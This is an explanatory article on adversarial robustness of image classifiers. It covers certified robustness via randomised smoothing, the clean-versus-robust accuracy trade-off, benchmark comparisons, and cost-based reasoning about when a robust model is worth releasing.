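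The verifier itself can also be proven correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) describes such a verifier. Its certified accuracy on MNIST was within 0.3 points of the best result from unverified tools, but its simple networks did much worse on CIFAR-10.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers, so it works with networks of any size or design. It builds a new classifier around the network. This classifier makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise to each, labels them with the network, and returns the most common label. The noise has standard deviation σ, and σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is about 64 brightness levels.

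Let p be the share of noisy copies that receive the top label. An attacker who moves the image by an L2 distance r moves the whole cloud of copies by r. The worst case is a network whose region for the top label ends at a flat wall, with the attacker moving the cloud straight towards it. For a share p of the copies to be on the safe side, the wall must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud. (Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations.) After the attack, the distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r. The top label keeps more than half of the votes as long as this is positive, so the certified radius is

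R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Cohen and colleagues proved the general theorem in 2019. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) states it with separate vote shares for the two most common labels, which gives the same formula when the second label gets all the remaining votes.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. An attack of size 0.5 would still leave the top label with at least 63% of the votes.

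Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it. Hedayatnia and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to choose the top label and another 10,000 to estimate its share. They then replace p with a lower confidence bound with a failure probability of 0.001. For a bound of 0.99, about 9,930 of the 10,000 copies must receive the top label. Even if all of them do, the bound is only 0.9993 and the radius 0.80, so certifying robustness to larger changes takes more samples or stronger noise.

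The failure probability applies to each image, so a test on 10,000 images could produce up to ten wrong certificates on average by chance. If the lower bound on p is below 0.5, the classifier abstains. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the same rule and sample sizes. An abstention does not count towards certified accuracy, but after deployment the system could pass the image to a person.

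The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not the network inside it, so a developer who certifies the vote but releases only the network has no guarantee. Certifying one image takes 10,100 passes through the network, about as much computation as a full AutoAttack run. AutoAttack runs only during testing, but smoothing also needs many passes for every input after release, though returning a label without a radius takes fewer than certification.

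### Current results with smoothing

Ordinary networks are bad at labelling such noisy images, so developers can train them on noisy images or use a diffusion model to remove the noise first. Gradient masking made earlier defences that cleaned their inputs appear more robust than they were. It cannot inflate this certificate, because the theorem holds for any base classifier, including one with a denoiser in front.

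Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the denoiser's errors produce images unlike those the network has learned to classify, so they fine-tuned the network on noise chosen to make those errors especially damaging.

| Data and L2 budget | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 62.8% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
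| ImageNet, 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 29% | 68% |

The tests used only 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, so the standard errors are about 2 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and up to 5 for ImageNet. At the smallest CIFAR-10 budget, an older method, SmoothAdv, does better, with 74.9% certified accuracy and 84.3% clean accuracy. At the customary budget of 0.5, both methods reach about 63% certified accuracy, while the top RobustBench model keeps 84.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. The RobustBench model is a different network, so the gap reflects both the looseness of the proofs and real differences in robustness.

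Diffusion models also add computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based ones. On ImageNet, it beats every method the paper compares it with except those that use diffusion.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for one norm guarantees little robustness under another. An L2 radius of 0.58 on a CIFAR-10 image covers changing every pixel value by at most 2.7 brightness levels, about a third of the usual L∞ budget.

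Existing certificates for real-world changes cover very little. In the 2026 competition, the best tools proved 93 of 100 problems in which a camera moves or turns slightly. The examples given are a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of a four-thousandth of a degree. Another benchmark used a generative model to produce slanted handwritten digits. Several tools proved 64 of its 72 cases, but those proofs cover only the slanted digits that the model can produce.

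One benchmark for text classifiers converts a sentence and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, draws a box around them, and tests whether the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The best tools proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the rest. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and an attacker's rewording may fall outside the box.

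The proof also covers only the steps from the network's input to its label. It does not cover the software that resizes an upload, tampering with the training data, or ways to bypass the classifier. Certified accuracy on a test set does not guarantee anything about a particular new image. However, a smoothed classifier can calculate a radius for each image it receives. If that radius exceeds the attacker's budget, the original image would have received the same label, though that label may still be wrong.

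A certificate is most useful when the network is small, the limits on its inputs have a physical meaning, and one failure could be disastrous. The competition includes networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, using only five inputs that describe the planes' positions and movements. Three tools settled all 186 problems, taking at most about two minutes per problem, and found 139 proofs and 47 violations. A proof also remains valid when someone invents a better attack, which helps if the developer cannot easily update the product, but retraining the network requires a new proof.

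The bank would learn more about its card checker by spending money first on attacks against the whole upload system than by spending the same amount on a certificate. The forger can make any edit that leaves the image looking like an ordinary photograph, so a proof that covers only changes of a few brightness levels would rule out little of the threat.

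## What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Developers usually make a classifier more robust through adversarial training, which tends to lower its clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training but 87.3% after adversarial training. Newer models have reduced this loss but not eliminated it, and researchers disagree about whether it is unavoidable.

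### Training on the worst permitted change

Adversarial training replaces each training image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause, and looks for the weights θ that make the average of these as low as possible:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Δ is again the set of permitted changes. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is training. At each update, the software runs an attack, such as seven steps of PGD, on a batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered versions. It has to repeat the attack at the next update because the weights have changed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that an update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

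The network also has a harder task because it must give the right label to every permitted variant of an image. The boundary between classes therefore has to bend around a small box instead of a point. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks could not do this and gave every image the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training.

Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) saw this on MNIST when they had few training images, because the altered images served as extra data. As they added real images, the benefit shrank, and clean accuracy eventually fell below that of ordinary training. To explain the fall, they built a classification problem simple enough to analyse exactly.

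### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Every input in this problem belongs to class +1 or class −1. Its first feature is also +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. The input also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η in class +1 or −η in class −1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time, but the average of many weak features predicts the class much better because their random parts cancel.

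An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06 from each weak feature of a class +1 input. This moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which is the mean for class −1. Subtracting 0.06 from a first feature of 1 leaves 0.94, so its sign stays correct.

| What the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under this attack |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 95% | 95% |
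| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of 100 weak features | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Average of 1,000 weak features | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Average of all 10,000 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

Ordinary training favours the last row because it has the highest clean accuracy. Combining the features more cleverly cannot remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, which is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%.

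The proof uses attacked inputs that the classifier cannot tell apart from unaltered ones. The first feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. To keep its error rate on unaltered inputs to 1%, a classifier must get at least four-fifths of that 5% right, which means following the weak features when they contradict the first one. But an attacked input of class +1 with a correct first feature looks the same as an unaltered input of class −1 with a wrong one. The classifier therefore follows the weak features on at least four-fifths of those attacked inputs too, and gets them wrong. Of the 95% of inputs whose first feature is correct, it gets at most a fifth right under attack, which is 19% of all inputs.

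More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the data itself. It is less clear that photographs have this structure. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored them. This supports the mechanism, but it does not show that a deep network must lose accuracy to become robust.

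### Ordinary errors and boundary errors

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's failures under attack into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs it gets right without an attack but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The classifier from the beginning, with 90% clean and 54% robust accuracy, has an ordinary error of 10% and a boundary error of 36%, which add up to a robust error of 46%.

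Their training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose how much weight to give each part. It minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's output and x′ is any permitted variant of x. The second term penalises any change in the output, even if the output was wrong to begin with. With β near zero, TRADES is almost ordinary training. With a very large β, the network does best by giving every image the same output, which is perfectly stable and useless.

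Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a range of values for β and tested it with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.2 points. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. The tradeoff depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, increasing β over the same full range raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

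Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict severely. They divide a line into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a robust error of 100%, because an attacker can always move a point into the neighbouring strip. A classifier that always gives the same label has a robust error of only 50%. But moving a point this way also changes its true label, which an adversarial perturbation is not supposed to do. The example is relevant to real images only if their classes lie equally close together.

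### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured that distance. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in L∞, so at least one pixel value differs by 54 brightness levels. The usual attacker can change each value by up to eight levels. After removing a few duplicate or very noisy images, they found that the classes in all four of their datasets were at least three times the attack budget apart.

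Yang and colleagues then proved that such separation makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier picks the class containing the nearest image. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct. The Tsipras construction doesn't meet this condition because its normal distributions overlap. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not inherent.

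The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. Building it would require knowing every image that belongs to each class, including images nobody has taken yet. Separation in L∞ is also a weak property, because two unrelated photographs almost always differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values. Most images would still be far apart if the labels were shuffled at random. A perfectly robust classifier would exist for those meaningless labels too, but no developer could train one to predict the labels of new images.

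Their experiments are more informative. They tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD, on both its training images and the test images:

| Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 99.84% | 93.45% |
| Test | 83.51% | 43.51% |

The network was both accurate and robust on its training images, but this did not carry over to new images. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to reduce such overfitting, helped somewhat. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. Clean accuracy was still below the 93.81% of an ordinary network.

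### Millions of additional images

If poor generalisation causes most of the loss, more training data should reduce it. The extra images do not need human labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, in which the developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label a larger collection, and runs robust training on all the images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that robust self-training mostly removes the trade-off in a simple artificial problem. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, training with only 8,000 labels and about half a million unlabelled images gave robust accuracy comparable to that of the best method using all the labels.

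Developers can also generate images. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper, used 50 million CIFAR-like images from a diffusion model. They varied the share of generated images in training and tested each network with 40 steps of PGD:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
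|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Both figures rose by about 17 points. Other designs would probably gain less, because vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data.

The extra data also seems to have changed the tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness that β controls. When Wu and colleagues lowered β from 6 to 2, clean accuracy rose from 93.07% to 95.21%, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 71%. Much of the loss in clean accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured may therefore have come from training on only 50,000 images. Tsipras and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with adversarial training improving clean accuracy when data was scarce and reducing it when there was more, but their CIFAR-10 experiments used no more than those 50,000 images.

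These results don't show that enough data would eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. Ordinary networks also improve with more images, so a fair comparison would train one on the same 50 million.

### Attacks that change what people see

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy on the usual definition of robust error, which compares the output for an altered image with the label of the original. Suppose 90% of people would call a picture a cat, but only 60% would say the same of a version altered within the permitted limits. A classifier that gave these probabilities would be as accurate as possible, but adversarial training would still penalise it for the drop to 60% and so push it towards outputs that change too little.

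Their alternative, SCORE, compares the classifier's output for each variant with the true probabilities for that variant. Under this definition, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so Pang and colleagues minimise a related quantity, for instance by measuring the error as a squared distance. Their models reached the top ranks on RobustBench at the time.

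The test still requires the original label for every variant, even with a new training objective. The objection therefore matters for reported robust accuracy only if the permitted changes alter what people see.

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such cases. Their best CIFAR-10 model had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the altered versions of those images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the right class, or if one person chose it with high confidence.

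By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The attack itself caused much of the difficulty, since the people's accuracy averaged 25 points lower on the altered images than on the originals. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

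All three people belonged to the research team, so the count of 727 is a rough estimate. They also checked only images that the network had misclassified, so removing invalid ones could only raise its score. Still, the result weakens the argument from separated classes, because two photographs of different classes may be far apart while one of them is very close to an image that people would put in another class. But invalid images do not explain most of the failures. Even if all 727 were among the 1,997 images in the model's boundary error, nearly two-thirds of that error would remain.

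### What 186 robust models gave up

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not how accurate an ordinarily trained model would have been. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, adds that comparison for all 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The clean-accuracy gap is a robust model's clean accuracy minus that of an ordinarily trained reference model. The average gap is negative for every reference model, so the table shows how many points lower the robust models score on average.

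| | CIFAR-10, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-100, L∞ | ImageNet, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 87.49% | 91.79% | 66.61% | 73.12% |
| Mean robust accuracy | 53.44% | 76.36% | 32.12% | 46.69% |
| Best ordinary model | 99.50% | 99.50% | 96.08% | 91.00% |
| Mean shortfall from the best ordinary model | 12.0 | 7.7 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| From the median ordinary model | 11.4 | 7.1 | 24.3 | 9.5 |
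| From an ordinary model of the same or similar architecture | 7.6 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| Exact architecture matches only | 7.9 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 8.5 |

The best and median ordinary accuracies come from public leaderboards on the website Papers with Code. The study also compares each robust model with the best ordinary model available in the year the robust model was published. This hardly changes the result, because ordinary models had already reached 99.50% on CIFAR-10 by 2020 and 91.00% on ImageNet by 2022.

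The right baseline for a robust model's clean accuracy depends on which other models the developer could release. A developer who could release any available model should compare it with the best ordinarily trained one. If hardware limits the choice of architecture, a comparison with an ordinarily trained model of the same architecture is more informative, because it comes closer to isolating the effect of robust training.

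The averages include many old models, but a developer today would start from the most robust ones. The clean accuracy of the ten most robust models is below that of the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, the latter also 5.9 points below the best ordinary model.

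That model uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. The technique blocks small variations in each group of internal features around the group's average over the training set, so an attacker can't exploit them. The modified network has the same architecture as the best one from Bartoldson and colleagues, nearly the same clean accuracy, and 1.6 points more robust accuracy. Blocking small variations can also flatten the gradients that attacks use, so a tester should use BPDA to check whether part of this gain comes from gradient masking.

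A serious weakness of the matched comparison is that, for 94 of its 184 models, no one had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, so the study uses a related one. For example, the baseline for WideResNet-70-16 is WideResNet-40-8, which has fewer layers and is half as wide. The larger network would probably be more accurate after ordinary training, so this substitution may hide part of the loss in clean accuracy. It may also explain why the most robust model on the L2 track scores 0.17 points above the ordinary model it is matched with. Using only exact matches avoids the problem but leaves nine models on the L2 track and ten on CIFAR-100.

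Even the exact matches combine results from different papers with different training methods. But Mądry and colleagues trained the same network both ways and measured a loss of 7.9 points. This equals the mean for exact matches on that track, which is reassuring.

The study's attempt to exclude ordinary models trained on extra data also seems to have failed in places. The best ImageNet result is 91.00% with or without the exclusion, even though it belongs to CoCa, which was trained on a huge collection of images and captions from outside ImageNet. Some figure captions contradict the results, including one that gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, so the tables are the safer source. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024.

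### Scaling up, and later results

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much larger models and datasets could achieve. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted formulas to the resulting losses. With perfect image quality, one formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. (The α and β here are fitted constants, unrelated to the TRADES weight.) The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains however large they become. In terms of accuracy, the formula predicts that robustness on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, close to the estimate for people.

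Reaching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time. The paper's best model took a little over 10²¹. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates so far, and it assumes 2024 training methods and network designs. The formulas were still useful at a smaller scale. According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for its training budget, and a network less than a third its size then beat it by about a point with the same amount of computation.

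Later progress has come from changes in design as well as scale. On CIFAR-10, the largest vision transformer from Wu and colleagues reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 3.7 points below that of the best ordinary model. VanillaBench does not include this transformer, and every model in that study's L∞ track for CIFAR-10 has a larger gap. On CIFAR-100, the same design reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, with clean accuracy still 13.6 points below that of the best ordinary model.

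A method said to overcome the trade-off may improve only on other robust models. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, report that their method "breaks the conventional clean-robust trade-off". It trains a network to ignore misleading backgrounds while keeping helpful ones. On ImageNet, its clean and robust accuracy were each about 1.2 points higher than with the researchers' previous method. But its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.92%, compared with the 96.0% VanillaBench lists for an ordinary network of the same architecture.

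### Combining an ordinary and a robust classifier

A developer can also keep both kinds of network and mix their outputs. For each class, the mixed classifier calculates

mixed probability = (1 − α) · ordinary probability + α · robust probability

and picks the class with the highest result. The mixing weight α must be at least one half, because an attacker can make the ordinary network almost 100% confident in a wrong class. The correct class then wins only if the robust network's probability for it exceeds its probability for the wrong class by more than (1 − α)/α. If α were below one half, the required lead would be more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

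With α = 0.6, the required lead is about 67 points. Suppose the image is a cat and the ordinary network puts all its probability on one class:

| Situation | Robust network | Ordinary network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, robust network wrong but unsure | Cat 30%, dog 50% | Cat 100% | Cat 58%, dog 30% |
| Attack, robust network right and confident | Cat 85%, dog 10% | Dog 100% | Cat 51%, dog 46% |
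| Attack, robust network right but unsure | Cat 60%, dog 30% | Dog 100% | Cat 36%, dog 58% |

Mixing therefore works well if the robust network's confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in many robust models, even under attack. Their method strengthens the pattern without retraining either network, by transforming the robust network's logits with a function that has three adjustable parameters. It also changes the ordinary network's output to a probability of 1 for its top class and 0 for the others, as in the table.

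On CIFAR-100, the mixture raised clean accuracy to 83.08%, from 75.22% for the best robust model without mixing, and lowered robust accuracy only from 42.67% to 41.80%. It reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% and 58.50% on ImageNet. VanillaBench lists this method as having the smallest gap on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 4.27 points, but that figure matches an earlier mixed classifier with 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy.

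The mixture has to run two networks on every input, and its all-or-nothing step has no useful gradient, so a standard attack could make it look more robust than it is. Bai and colleagues designed adaptive attacks to avoid this problem. A developer can change α after training to favour clean or robust accuracy, but each setting produces a different classifier, which the tester has to attack separately.

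## Weighing robust and clean accuracy in a release decision

A developer who has tested several classifiers has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy for each, and usually no classifier is best on both. Five CIFAR-10 classifiers illustrate the choice, with robust accuracies given for L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The 0% robust accuracy is an assumption, but a safe one, because the ordinarily trained model on RobustBench's list scores 0.00%.

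| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model | 99.50% | 0% |
| Largest vision transformer from Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| MixedNUTS mixture | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Best network from Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse version of that network | 93.60% | 75.28% |

### Minimums, floors and plots

The simplest rule sets a minimum for each figure before testing. With minimums of 95% clean and 70% robust accuracy, only the vision transformer passes. An auditor can easily check such a rule, and the developer cannot adjust it to suit the results. But it treats a near miss as a complete failure. If the robust minimum were 75%, the transformer would fail by three images in 10,000, and none of the five classifiers would pass.

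Each minimum therefore needs a reason other than being a round number. For example, if a bank receives 10,000 genuine identity cards a day and its staff can recheck 500 wrongly rejected ones, its card checker has to accept at least 95% of genuine cards.

If several classifiers pass both minimums, the developer can set a floor for robust accuracy and release the classifier with the best clean accuracy above it. This suits a product that has to withstand some attacks but would gain little from more robustness. With a floor of 65%, the developer would again choose the transformer.

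A developer who can't yet justify any minimum can plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy and discard every classifier that another one beats on both. The transformer beats the mixture and the network from Bartoldson and colleagues, which leaves three candidates. The plot isn't enough to decide between those three. It also omits running costs, which could justify keeping a small, fast classifier that a larger one beats on both figures.

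### Counting a weak classifier as useless

Some classifiers are worthless below a certain accuracy. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, give the example of a machine that reads handwritten addresses. Above a 5% error rate, correcting the machine's mistakes might take more work than the machine saves, and the post office would then have no reason to prefer 90% accuracy to 80%.

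Their measure gives a classifier no credit for any budget at which its accuracy is below a threshold τ. It is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, up to the point where the curve first drops below τ:

EVP(τ) = ∫ a(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to the budget where a(ε) falls below τ

Here a(ε) is the accuracy under an attack with budget ε. Take two invented classifiers, with the budget in brightness levels:

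| Budget | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Classifier B | 88% | 82% | 75% | 67% | 58% |

With τ at 70% and straight lines between the points, A is usable up to a budget of 3 levels and B up to 5.25. The areas are 250 for A and 418 for B. With τ at 90%, A's area falls to 62 and B's to zero, because B's accuracy is below 90% even without an attack.

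McCoppin and colleagues found the same reversal with real networks. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 with three adversarially trained versions. The ordinary network scored highest for thresholds above about 95%, and the version trained against the smallest changes scored highest between 85% and 95%. At lower thresholds, a version trained against larger changes scored highest.

For developers without a threshold of their own, McCoppin and colleagues suggest defaults based on the number of classes: 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for 1,000. These defaults only show that a classifier does better than guessing. A card checker with 75% accuracy would be useless to a bank, so the threshold has to come from the application, as they recommend. The measure also weights every budget up to the cut-off equally, although an attacker might use only one.

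### What a single score assumes

Many people would like one number that combines clean and robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* deliberately offers none, on the grounds that any such number hides information. A weighted average shows what it hides. Suppose the score is

(1 − w) · clean accuracy + w · robust accuracy

An average of clean and robust accuracy that gives robust accuracy a weight of w is the share of correct answers the classifier would give if attackers altered a share w of its inputs. A plain average of the two assumes that half of all inputs are attacks. It gives the best ordinary model 49.8% and the MeanSparse network 84.4%, but that gap would be irrelevant to a developer who expects one attack in 10,000 inputs.

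The objection is convincing for leaderboards and published comparisons, because their readers face different attackers. But a particular developer eventually has to combine clean and robust accuracy somehow, and can at least choose the weight w openly.

### The break-even share of attacked inputs

Let ρ be the share of inputs that attackers alter. Write C₀ and R₀ for the ordinary model's clean and robust accuracy, and C₁ and R₁ for the robust model's. The shares of correct answers are

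ordinary model: (1 − ρ) · C₀ + ρ · R₀

robust model: (1 − ρ) · C₁ + ρ · R₁

They are equal when (1 − ρ) · (C₀ − C₁) = ρ · (R₁ − R₀). Solving for ρ gives

break-even share = clean loss / (clean loss + robust gain)

where the clean loss is C₀ − C₁ and the robust gain is R₁ − R₀. Below this share the ordinary model gives more correct answers, and above it the robust model does.

The MeanSparse network's clean accuracy is 5.90 percentage points lower than the best ordinary model's, and its robust accuracy is 75.28 points higher. The two models are equally accurate overall when attackers alter 5.90/(5.90 + 75.28), or 7.3%, of inputs. If attackers alter 730 of 10,000 inputs, for example, each model labels about 9,225 correctly.

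An error under attack may also be more harmful than an ordinary one. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that a lender can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, whereas a fraudster may already have laundered the money. If an attacked error costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the robust gain counts k times:

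break-even share = clean loss / (clean loss + k · robust gain)

| Comparison | Clean loss | Robust gain | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse network and best ordinary model | 5.90 | 75.28 | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| MeanSparse network and ordinary model of a similar architecture (95.34%) | 1.74 | 75.28 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Vision transformer and best ordinary model | 3.74 | 74.97 | 4.8% | 0.5% |

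The break-even share of 2.3% is probably too low, because the ordinary model in that comparison is a much smaller network. If the larger architecture reached 97% clean accuracy after ordinary training, the break-even share would be 4.3%.

The formula also works for choosing between two robust models. The MeanSparse network's clean accuracy is 2.16 points lower than the transformer's and its robust accuracy is 0.31 points higher, so it is the better choice only if attackers alter more than 87% of the inputs.

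Older robust models were worthwhile only when attacks were far more common. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) made the same comparison for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with and without adversarial training. They found that the robust version broke even when about 17% of inputs were attacks.

### How attackers and costs change the result

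The formula uses robust accuracy from a white-box test, but a real attacker may know much less about the model. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most a third of the time. If a third of attacks on the best ordinary model succeed, its accuracy under attack is about 66%. Even if the same attacks never fooled the MeanSparse network, its robust accuracy would be only 27 points higher, and the break-even share would rise from 7.3% to about 18%.

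The break-even share also rises if the attacker uses perturbations that the robust model was not trained against. One of the strongest L∞ models in the tests by Scionis and colleagues kept only 11.3% accuracy under L1 perturbations. With a gain that small, a clean loss of 5.9 points breaks even at 34%. A stronger attack may also reduce the gain later.

Clean and robust accuracy don't account for training and running costs or for differences between classes. For a bank, accepting a forged card costs far more than rechecking a genuine one.

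The biggest simplification is assuming that ρ stays the same whichever model the developer releases. Samsinger and colleagues instead model attackers who compare costs and rewards and attack only if it pays. Suppose that preparing an altered image costs €5, a failure costs another €20 because the attacker loses an account, and a success earns €50. Attacking pays if the chance of success is above 36%. Attacks on the ordinary model always succeed, so they pay. Attacks on the MeanSparse network succeed about 25% of the time, so a rational attacker would not attack it.

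The robust model would then face no attacks, and would be worth releasing if attackers could otherwise alter more than 5.9% of the inputs. But because the developer would see no attacks, they might conclude that the robust model was unnecessary and replace it, which could bring the attackers back. Samsinger and colleagues conclude that the largest share of inputs an attacker could alter may matter most in practice. Developers rarely know this share, but they can limit it, for example by restricting uploads per account.

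### The case against robust models in most applications

Raff and colleagues argue that most applications have no immediate need for a robust model. They use a similar break-even calculation, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of predictions that are attacked. The two models break even when the robust model's clean accuracy is lower by A · p. If A is 95% and p is 1%, the robust model needs at least 94.05% clean accuracy.

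This calculation favors robust models because it assumes that they are as accurate under attack as without one. A model with 75.28% robust accuracy would need 94.24%. Raff and colleagues also say that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That seems high, because Bartoldson and colleagues estimate a factor of nine for each update with a ten-step attack.

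Their main argument is that p is usually close to zero, because an attacker with full access to a company's systems normally has easier options. Someone who can alter a hospital's scans undetected could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. Malware writers can hide their code with standard packing tools, without calculating a perturbation.

Raff and colleagues examined eight published cases of supposedly real attacks and found that ordinary security measures would have dealt with most of them. In one case, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million with false invoices. In-person registration and a cryptographic key for each user would have made the fraud much harder. A network trained against tiny pixel changes would probably still have accepted the deepfakes.

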